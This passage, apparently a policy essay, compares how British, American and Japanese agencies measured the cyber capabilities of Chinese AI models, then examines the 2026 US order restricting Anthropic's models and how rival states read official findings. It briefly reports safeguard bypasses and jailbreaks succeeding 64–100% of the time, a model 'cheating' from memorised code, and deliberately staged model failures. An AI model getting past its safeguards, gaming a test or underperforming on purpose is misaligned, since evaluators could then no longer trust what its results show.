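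The American estimates come from two CAISI reports. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026, puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities and with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, overall. In May, CAISI had judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be level with GPT-5 overall, about eight months behind the frontier.

| Model | Assessor | What was measured | Closest American model | Lag |
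|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
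| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5 | 8 months |

When the agencies asked nearly the same question about GLM-5.2, they picked the same American model. AISI's own two estimates for GLM-5.2 agree less closely, differing by almost three months.

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek gives equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on one set of competition mathematics, but lost by 44% to 60% on PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another programming language. A single overall figure doesn't show this unevenness. AISI's five-month figure covers only hacking.

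In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the overall lag is two months longer than the cyber lag, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of domain matters. If the difference were the same for DeepSeek, CAISI's overall lag of eight months would correspond to about six in cyber, close to AISI's five. This is only a guess, because CAISI did not give a separate cyber lag in its DeepSeek report, and it estimated the model's one cyber score (32%) from a subset of the tasks.

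The choice of benchmarks can change the estimate even more. DeepSeek's own results showed its model on par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two sets of tasks that developers could not look up, on which DeepSeek's model did worse. CAISI's figure deserves more trust here, because a developer can pick the tests that suit its model.

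CAISI also changed its measure between the two reports. The July report's benchmark results cover only four domains and omit the abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek had scored 46% to Opus 4.6's 63%. So the drop in the reported lag from eight months in May to six in July does not show that Chinese developers had caught up by two months.

Reference models come out at intervals, which adds some error to estimates of how far another model lags behind. Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If a Chinese model falls slightly short of Opus 4.6 and the tester matches it with Opus 4.5, its estimated lag grows by almost three months. Differences of a month or two between agencies' estimates therefore mean little.

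The apparently large difference in computing budgets probably matters less. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the short tasks, and CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens on its capture-the-flag tasks. CAISI's weighted count is the sum of all the tokens a model writes, 23% of the new tokens it reads, and 2% of all the tokens it reads, including repeats. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones, and reads 10 million in total because it rereads its history at every step would use only 492,000 weighted tokens, about half its budget. CAISI's budget may therefore be larger in practice. In any case, AISI repeated its comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, and each Chinese model still matched the same closed models.

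Finally, AISI and CAISI score models differently. AISI averages success rates, while CAISI uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then converts the capability levels to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May, Opus 4.6 had 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of success on the same task. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time.

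This method lets CAISI combine benchmarks that not every model has taken. But it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which works poorly for a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. CAISI reduces this problem by fitting a separate scale for cyber, and its result for GLM-5.2 on that scale agrees with AISI's.

The agencies can even seem to disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites the May report as evidence that Chinese models are losing ground. AISI found that open-weight models were gaining ground in cyber, after trailing by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. These findings could both be right, because they cover different domains and because a gap can grow in capability while it shrinks in time. For example, if the leading models gain 20 points a month and the followers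 are eight months behind, the gap is 160 points. If the leaders speed up to 30 points a month and the lag shrinks to six months, the gap grows to 180 points.

A lag also doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that governments should look at what Chinese systems can do as well as how far behind they are. If the most advanced models improve fast enough, a model six months behind them can still be more capable than any that defenders faced the year before.

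### One benchmark, several testers

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, shows how much results vary when different agencies give the same test. Each of its 41 tasks is built on a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model has to turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Programs run the attack and check how far it gets, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code.

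CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on this test. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for the same model. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.2 twice and published the results in October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The table shows the Japanese institute's scores for GLM-5.2, its successor GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8, converted to percentages.

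| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% (best of three attempts) | 38.1% |
| AISI and CAISI together | 24% | Not tested | Not reported |
| Japan, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | Not repeated |

The Japanese institute expected GLM-5.3 to be stronger than GLM-5.2, but its first test wrongly showed a much weaker model. When the testers read the records, they found that the model had never submitted its work for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings in the software that connected the model to the test. Two controlled how the software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the third specified explicitly that the model should use its reasoning mode. The score rose almost fourteenfold, and the model reached the highest level on eight tasks, compared with none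 for GLM-5.2. The institute could not say which setting had mattered most.

If it had published the first score, Japan and the United States would have seemed to disagree completely about whether GLM-5.3 was a major advance. The disagreement would have come from a software setting, but a foreign ministry might have looked for a political explanation.

The institute had tested GLM-5.3 partly because others had reported that it was good at attacks, so its low score before the correction looked suspicious. If testers search hard for mistakes only when a result surprises them, their results will drift towards what people already believe. Agencies can avoid this by checking the records just as carefully when a score matches their expectations.

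Once the settings were right, the testers' scores for GLM-5.2 ranged from 21% to 24%. The remaining gap for GLM-5.3 is at least partly due to scoring, since CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and Japan ran each task once. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on one attempt, it has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three. In the Japanese results, GLM-5.3 scored about 31 points higher than GLM-5.2, far more than the variation between testers.

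Comparing different governments' results would not reliably show smaller improvements. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32%, eight points more than GLM-5.2. That difference is meaningful because the same people tested both models. If one government had tested Kimi K3 and another had tested GLM-5.2, much of the gap could have come from differences in their test settings.

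The test is cheap enough for other governments to repeat. The Japanese institute estimated the usage fees for running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks at $679. An agency without an arrangement with an American developer can therefore check its methods by running an open-weight model that others have already tested and comparing its scores with theirs.

CAISI's comparison columns also include capability results for leading American models, which the Trump administration has reportedly told it to stop publishing. In the July report, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close together on capture-the-flag tasks, at 65.6% and 70.5%. AISI had also found them close on such tasks, with GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview was well ahead, at 57.2% to 40.7%. A government that had seen only the capture-the-flag results would have had no reason to treat Mythos Preview as special.

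### When agreement adds evidence

A second agency's agreement makes a result more convincing only if that agency could have reached a different answer. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being a capability jump before any tests, and an agency reports a jump 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't.

In 100 such cases, 20 models are real jumps, and the agency reports 16 of them. It also wrongly reports 16 of the other 80 models. So after one report, the chance that the jump is real is 16 in 32, or 50%. If a second agency tests those 32 models independently, it also reports a jump for about 13 of the 16 real cases and about 3 of the 16 false ones, so the chance rises to 80% when both agencies report a jump. If the second agency only repeats the first one's conclusion, it reports all 32 and the chance is still 50%.

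Real agencies are usually somewhere in between. The other figures in this table follow from the same assumptions.

| Reports | Chance that the jump is real |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One agency reports a jump | 50% |
| A second agency copies it | 50% |
| The second copies half the time and otherwise tests independently | 60% |
| A fault in a test that both use causes half of each agency's false alarms | About 59% |
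| Two independent agencies report a jump | 80% |
| Three independent agencies report a jump | 94% |
| One reports a jump and an independent one reports none | 20% |

Even partial dependence between two reports removes most of the benefit of having the second. When two equally reliable agencies disagree, a reader with no other information has no reason to change the view they held before reading either report.

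Government testers share tests and software. AISI and CAISI's joint assessment uses AISI's range, The Last Ones, and both Japan and CAISI use ExploitBench. CAISI runs its agents with Inspect, testing software that AISI develops, so a fault in Inspect could affect both countries' results.

Governments that rely on the same public test can also all make the same mistake. The V8 flaws in ExploitBench are already known, and the Japanese institute warned that a model might have seen published fixes or attacks during training. The security company Irregular found a related problem when it hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Cutting off internet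 access would not have prevented this. Irregular used a different test, so its figure can't be applied to ExploitBench. But if memory does inflate ExploitBench scores, three governments could agree on a score and all overestimate the model's ability to work out for itself how to exploit an unfamiliar flaw.

Developers are another shared influence on governments' results. They supply closed models with the safeguards off, explain how to run them and may brief several governments on the same findings. They also influence tests of open-weight models. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Specialist contractors could have the same effect if two governments hired the same firm, since both would miss whatever the firm overlooked.

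Shared intelligence is the hardest source to trace. Two allied agencies may each cite "our assessment" when both rely on the same report from a third. An outsider can't see this, and an official who receives the second assessment may not be able to either.

The agreement over GLM-5.2 holds up fairly well by these standards. AISI used its own short tasks, while CAISI used ExploitBench and a set of capture-the-flag tasks it built from an American training site. However, AISI's post mentions Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July, so the post probably appeared after CAISI's report, and AISI's staff may have known CAISI's result. The match with Opus 4.6 is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than a fully independent result would be, though stronger than a copied conclusion.

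Agreement from a body with fewer of these connections would be stronger evidence. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for example, has run its own AI safety tests since April 2024 and works with Chinese companies through an industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If the academy published a cyber result for GLM-5.3 that matched CAISI's, the two bodies would be unlikely to have made the same mistake, unless it came from a public benchmark they both used.

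Outsiders also see only the results that governments release. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the government kept the results internal for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the department that CAISI no longer published results on models' ability to manipulate their output. If agencies release only the findings that suit them, different governments' published results will agree more often than their full results do.

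### Four sources of disagreement

When two governments disagree, more testing helps in some cases and is useless in others.

| Source of the disagreement | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different meanings of "jump" | Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, but on average got about as far as Opus 4.6, a model five months older | Each government says which sense it means |
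| Different tests | GLM-5.2 is four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on a simulated network | Each agency runs the other's tests |
| Different access | AISI never received Claude Mythos 5.1 | Both agencies test the same version with the same safeguards, budget and settings |
| Different readings of one result | Some see GLM-5.3 as the end of a safe American lead, others as the usual lag | Dated predictions that later events can prove wrong |

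Governments can seem to disagree about the facts when they only mean different things by "jump", as the results for Kimi K3 show. AISI and CAISI judged the model "significantly below" the most recent frontier models. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, while the American models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. But Kimi K3 had completed an entire attack on a small, undefended network, and anyone could soon download it. A ministry that asks about the trend will see nothing unusual in these results, while one that asks what criminals can now run on their own computers may see a jump, even though both would accept the same figures.

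Differences in access are easy to fix in principle, and open-weight models remove most of them once the weights are published. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published its weights, and the way the company hosted the model limited them to a few tests. They estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models. Access may also explain the gap between Japan's 32.6% for Opus 4.8 and CAISI's 38.1%, since CAISI tested a version with the outer safeguards switched off, but different settings could explain the gap just as well.

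Differences in interpretation are the hardest to resolve. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own tests, the researchers, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 was good at building complete attacks without help, much as Mythos Preview had been. They also got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. In a November report that combined the findings, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee of the House of Representatives concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind the American frontier" in areas such as cyber security.

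CAISI's ranking supports a weaker claim than that, because it compares GLM-5.3 only with other open-weight models. The comparison with Mythos Preview comes from a company that competes with Z.ai, but it is plausible because GLM-5.3's ExploitBench scores are close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, a lag of about four months. In July, AISI had already estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, so a British analyst could see the release as consistent with that forecast, even though the committees saw it as the collapse of an old assumption. The new development is that an open-weight model seems to have repeated an unusually large advance as quickly as earlier ones repeated ordinary advances, at least in writing exploits. AISI had said in July that its figures could not be used to predict this.

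### Testing together

The British and American institutes have tested models together since 2024, when both were called AI safety institutes. NIST lists their joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The two institutes later published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model came out.

A joint test produces one result from two institutes. In the probability example it counts as a single report, though probably a better one, because two teams have looked for mistakes. It also combined what each institute does best, AISI's simulated network and CAISI's statistical scale. However, it doesn't show how much the institutes' results would have differed if they had worked separately.

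Ten governments, including the British and American ones, also share evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems. Just Security's contributor wants the network's closest partners to go further and routinely assess models together, which he argues would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions on Chinese models as American protectionism.

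Shared methods may well make a finding harder to dismiss, but they don't necessarily make it more likely to be correct. They make scores comparable, but also spread any fault in the method to everyone who uses it. To get both comparable scores and an independent check, agencies could first run one common benchmark with identical settings and see how much their scores vary. They could then add private tests that they design separately and don't discuss until each agency has written down its conclusion. The GLM-5.2 comparison came close to this arrangement by accident.

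### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies' leaders wrote. They told organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet, install updates faster and prepare for breaches, and admitted that none of this advice was new.

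As evidence, the statement's six signatures are much closer to one report than to six independent ones, because the leaders signed a single text, two of them lead American agencies, and they describe their partnership as one that shares threat information. With the figures from the earlier example, one report would raise the chance of a jump from 20% to 50%, while six independent reports would raise it to 99.9%. The text does not show which agencies had tested a model themselves or whether any of them had doubts.

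Even as one report, the statement is weak evidence about any particular model. The leaders named no model or test, and CyberScoop points out that they did not cite classified sources or methods. They did not say which expectations they had in mind, so it would be hard to show later that the forecast was wrong. The forecast could have come from test results, secret intelligence, conversations with developers, or AISI's published work on Mythos Preview. In the last case, counting the statement alongside AISI's report would count the same evidence twice.

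The joint warning was soon repeated, sometimes in stronger terms. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) is the same text on another website. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) issued its own appeal two days after the joint statement, which it said its appeal followed. New Zealand's NCSC wrote in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that frontier AI can find and exploit flaws at "unprecedented speed and scale", a phrase missing from the joint text. CyberScoop interpreted the agencies as expecting abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 to become broadly available within the year, although they had mentioned neither the model nor that timeframe. Someone who read all of these could believe that many bodies had independently reached an alarming view.

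The statement is more useful as evidence of what the five governments were willing to tell companies together. By signing it, they committed to the same advice, which helps companies that operate in several of these countries. They could do this without settling whether any model marked a capability jump.

American intelligence agencies have a better format for joint judgements. Their standards separate how likely something is from how confident the analysts are in their evidence, and define "probably" as a likelihood of 55% to 80%. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, without defining the word. National Intelligence Estimates can also record an agency's dissent. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and it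 turned out to be right. If the Five Eyes agencies had used this format, readers would have known whether all six were equally sure and what would have changed their minds.

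## How other states read an official finding

When one government declares that a model is a capability jump, other governments learn about both the model and what that government wants. The declaration can justify export limits, spending or new rules, or advertise a national lead, while denying a jump can protect an industry or calm the public. Foreign officials can rarely repeat the tests, so they have to judge how much of the statement comes from evidence and how much from policy.

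### Telling a motive from a technical difference

If a government would have announced the same finding whatever the tests showed, the announcement adds no information, like the copied report in the earlier probability example. Each motive for announcing a finding should leave different evidence.

| Possible motive | Signs of the motive | Signs of an honest technical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a model a jump to justify export limits | Equally capable models from favoured companies stay on sale abroad | Officials cite a test result and lift the limits when the risk falls |
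| Calling it a jump to win funding | Only the agency that would get the money sees a jump | A body with no share in the money gets the same result |
| Calling it a jump to support regulation | The agency publishes only results that favour the rules | It also publishes results that weaken the case |
| Calling it a jump to advertise a national lead | Only the country's own models get dramatic findings | Foreign models get equal credit for equal scores |
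| Denying a jump to protect an industry | Officials call the model ordinary but restrict it on their own networks | They publish the failed attempts, with budgets and settings |
| Denying a jump to calm the public | Banks and power companies get a more alarming message in private | Public and private advice agree |

The timing of a finding proves little by itself, because governments often order tests when they have a decision to make. A government with a motive can still be right. The Trump administration would like Chinese models to look weak, but CAISI's estimate of a four-month cyber lag for GLM-5.2 matched the one from AISI, which had less to gain.

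### The June order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

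On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. His department had first evaluated what Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) calls "diversion risks". Fable 5 had more safeguards but did not return until 1 July, the day after the controls ended. The controls had lasted 18 days. This order would make sense if officials cared mainly about who held the model, since they could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

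In a private letter, the department told Anthropic that it now needed an export licence. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users. Export control experts doubted that the department had the authority, because customers use these models remotely and the rules do not control remote access. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) also quotes Lutnick's stated reason, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

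Other people in or near the government gave different reasons. An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). A person cited in Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix a bypass of the safeguards or withdraw the model, Reuters reported.

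Fear of Chinese access would justify limits on any valuable model, whether it marked a jump or continued a trend. Of the reasons given, the remark about strengthening American systems comes closest to a finding about capability, because it implies that those systems could not yet withstand the model. But the official who made it was unnamed and gave no test result.

Anthropic disputed the order the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling a model for such a flaw would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at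 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass by prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, the Amazon report revealed a gap in the safeguards but no new ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the report could check it on available models.

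The company's reply addresses only part of the government's case. A harmless bypass does not rule out a foreign intelligence service obtaining Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments and said the letter had not needed review by other departments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its old and its improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. These accounts are compatible if the department trusted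 the safeguards on Fable 5 but worried about Mythos 5 being stolen or passed on, though that would make it harder to explain why Fable 5 was the last to return.

Politics may also explain the order. President Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", and Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreign users. OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were not simply targeting Anthropic. But Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, after officials had failed to persuade it to act voluntarily. Whatever the motive, the order became a warning to American developers. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

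### How allies read the order

Allied politicians mostly discussed their dependence on American suppliers and said little about whether the model was dangerous. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the situation showed what can happen with "overreliance on certain models". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) also quotes the research firm Gartner, which said no government had cut off an AI model that customers were already using before. Politicians from rival parties in France and the Netherlands, including Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, joined calls for Europe to have its own AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

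Cameron Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, thought the order "brands allies as adversaries". His article *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Before the cutoff, Kerry had heard foreign diplomats complain that Project Glasswing had at first admitted only American participants. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation with security concerns that also affected allies.

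An ally could instead have taken the order as some evidence that officials sincerely feared the model, because the administration wanted to export American AI and was still willing to damage those exports. The order's breadth weakened that evidence. It treated a Canadian hospital the same as a Russian spy agency, and gave neither country's government a reason it could check. Britain was better able than most to judge the American claims, because AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and could compare the claims with its own results.

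The order also gave allies a reason to look at Chinese alternatives. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that open-weight Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses. He added that no other country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make Washington reconsider.

### What Chinese observers made of Mythos

In April, Chinese commentators were less sceptical of Mythos Preview than many Western ones. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated Chinese reactions and found grudging respect, with few people loudly doubting Anthropic's claims. An anonymous security researcher thought attackers could not yet use the published flaws to empty anyone's payment account, but that such models would let unskilled people attempt attacks that once took experts months. Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, compared the restricted release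 to collecting protection money. It warned that if American companies stopped selling their best models, Chinese developers might struggle to catch up because they could no longer study those models or train on their answers.

State media and the trade press presented the model as a reason to invest. The state-run Global Times described its skill as a double-edged sword that could find hidden flaws but also make attacks easier, and proposed a Chinese solution (Ma, in *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案*). China Electronics News (2026) said industry insiders were calling Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon grade" model, and predicted that Chinese companies with their own security models would benefit. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, used nearly the same phrase in June. He then promoted his company's product, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026). OODA Loop's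 *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reports that he also claimed Mythos had made finding flaws a hundred times faster.

Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, gave a more political reading. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) described a "generational leap" in reasoning and in finding vulnerabilities. It called Anthropic's list of approved users an "exclusive AI club" and concluded that China needed independent technology.

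None of this is an independent assessment of the model's ability. Li cites no tests, and the Global Times account relies on Anthropic's announcement and Financial Times reporting. Everyone who based an argument on the claims also benefited from accepting them. A company could use them to sell a rival product, and a state institute could use them to argue for self-reliance. Chinese institutes would have had just as little evidence for calling Mythos ordinary.

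Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China argued that Glasswing's members could learn of the serious flaws Mythos had found and prepare fixes early, while Chinese companies could not. This argument does not depend on whether Mythos was a jump. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same open-source software and many of the same operating systems in which Mythos found those flaws. Fixes to open-source code become public once its maintainers release them, so Chinese companies are at a disadvantage mainly until then, though attackers need only a short time to exploit a flaw.

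Chinese officials seem to have worried about the same thing. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* cites an August Bloomberg report that they thought Mythos and other Anthropic models could become offensive weapons, asked why China could not have access for normal purposes, and were considering countermeasures. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* contrasts these private worries with Beijing's public promotion of cheap, open models. Private worries are usually better evidence of what officials believe than speeches are, but these accounts reached the press just before a summit, so they could also have been leaked as a bargaining move.

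The New York Times reported that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos and was immediately refused, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. The request does not show what Beijing believed, because someone who wanted to test the model and someone who wanted to complain about exclusion would both have asked for access.

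Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to talk. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Washington could use the incident channel to tell Beijing that an escaped agent was not a deliberate attack, and Beijing could compare that warning with what it saw on its own networks. Sharing assessments would be a bigger step, because the recipient would have to trust tests it had not run on a model it could not use.

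### Britain's warning and the G20

Burnham chose the G20 as the forum for an AI agreement before AISI's directors sent him their letter about self-improving AI. In September he said he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single global set of principles and standards, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. The letter is dated 29 November, and he read from it the next day when he warned MPs of a "tipping point".

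A foreign ministry could reasonably suspect that the finding was made to support the policy. But in their letter, the directors emphasised their uncertainty and gave reasons why progress might slow. People writing only to promote a treaty would probably have left both out.

Burnham's evidence about attacks was weaker. He said AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown of the reports and that investigators had not established who attacked the department. Other governments can't tell whether criminals were using AI more, victims were reporting more attacks, or people were quicker to blame AI.

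Under the planned "Manchester Compact", people should be able to control AI systems and intervene when they go wrong, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and the public should benefit. Burnham wants leaders to sign it in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. AISI expects to publish proposed technical standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The plan does not yet settle who would count as independent, which is the hardest question for rival states.

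Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, ITPro reports. This could help governments that had to rely on the developer's account to judge Mythos Preview in April. AISI could teach them its methods and help them test open-weight models, but it probably couldn't share closed models that companies had lent it. Countries that relied on AISI's methods would get better at testing models but would still depend partly on AISI.

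AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's warning with President Trump's September post that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The post came two months before the warning, but it gives little reason to expect US support for a compact. AP also reports that CAISI, under its new name, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. Still, the US and UK governments agreed in September to work together on using AI to defend critical infrastructure. By early December there was little public sign of how Brussels or Beijing would respond.

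The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the closer groups in which Britain usually shares assessments. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or rivalry. He sees this as evidence of lasting cooperation. But diplomats can easily agree to leave a word out of a text, and the G20's 2019 AI principles are not binding.

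Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park is a more telling precedent. The United States and China were among 28 countries that agreed to work towards shared responsibility for AI's risks. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that China did not attend the second day, which was for countries "with shared values", and that a smaller group of like-minded governments and companies agreed to test models before release.

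### Sharing findings with a rival

Supporters of sharing argue that a government that can't see its rival's results will tend to assume the worst. The history of nuclear testing gives this argument some support. In the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of exploding bombs above an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. Some seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same bomb looked larger there. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the two sides compared measurements without exchanging bomb designs. The treaty that set the limit came into force in 1990 with stronger verification.

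AI capability is harder to compare than the yield of a bomb, because a model's score depends on its prompts, tools and token budget. Openness may also repair less trust than its supporters hope. Kerry recalls that after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, the US government declassified many documents and appointed independent reviewers. European distrust lasted anyway, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data.

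Critics also worry that a detailed report on a simulated attack shows rivals which protections failed and how little it cost to defeat them. The report may also encourage rivals to build something similar, as Chinese commentators urged after Anthropic's announcement, though China would probably have tried anyway. Governments could reduce the first risk by exchanging scores, budgets and numbers of attempts while keeping the attack methods private.

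A government could also stage the result. To look stronger, it could choose an easy network, show only the best of many runs or have human experts help in secret. To look weaker, it could give the model a small budget or tell it to fail. Observers would catch few of these tricks by watching a demonstration that the host designed.

Several methods would make staging harder without handing over the model:

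- **Sealed predictions.** Before testing, a government publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its test plan and forecast. When it later releases the documents, anyone can recalculate the code and see that nothing has changed. This prevents quiet rewriting but does not make a bad test good.
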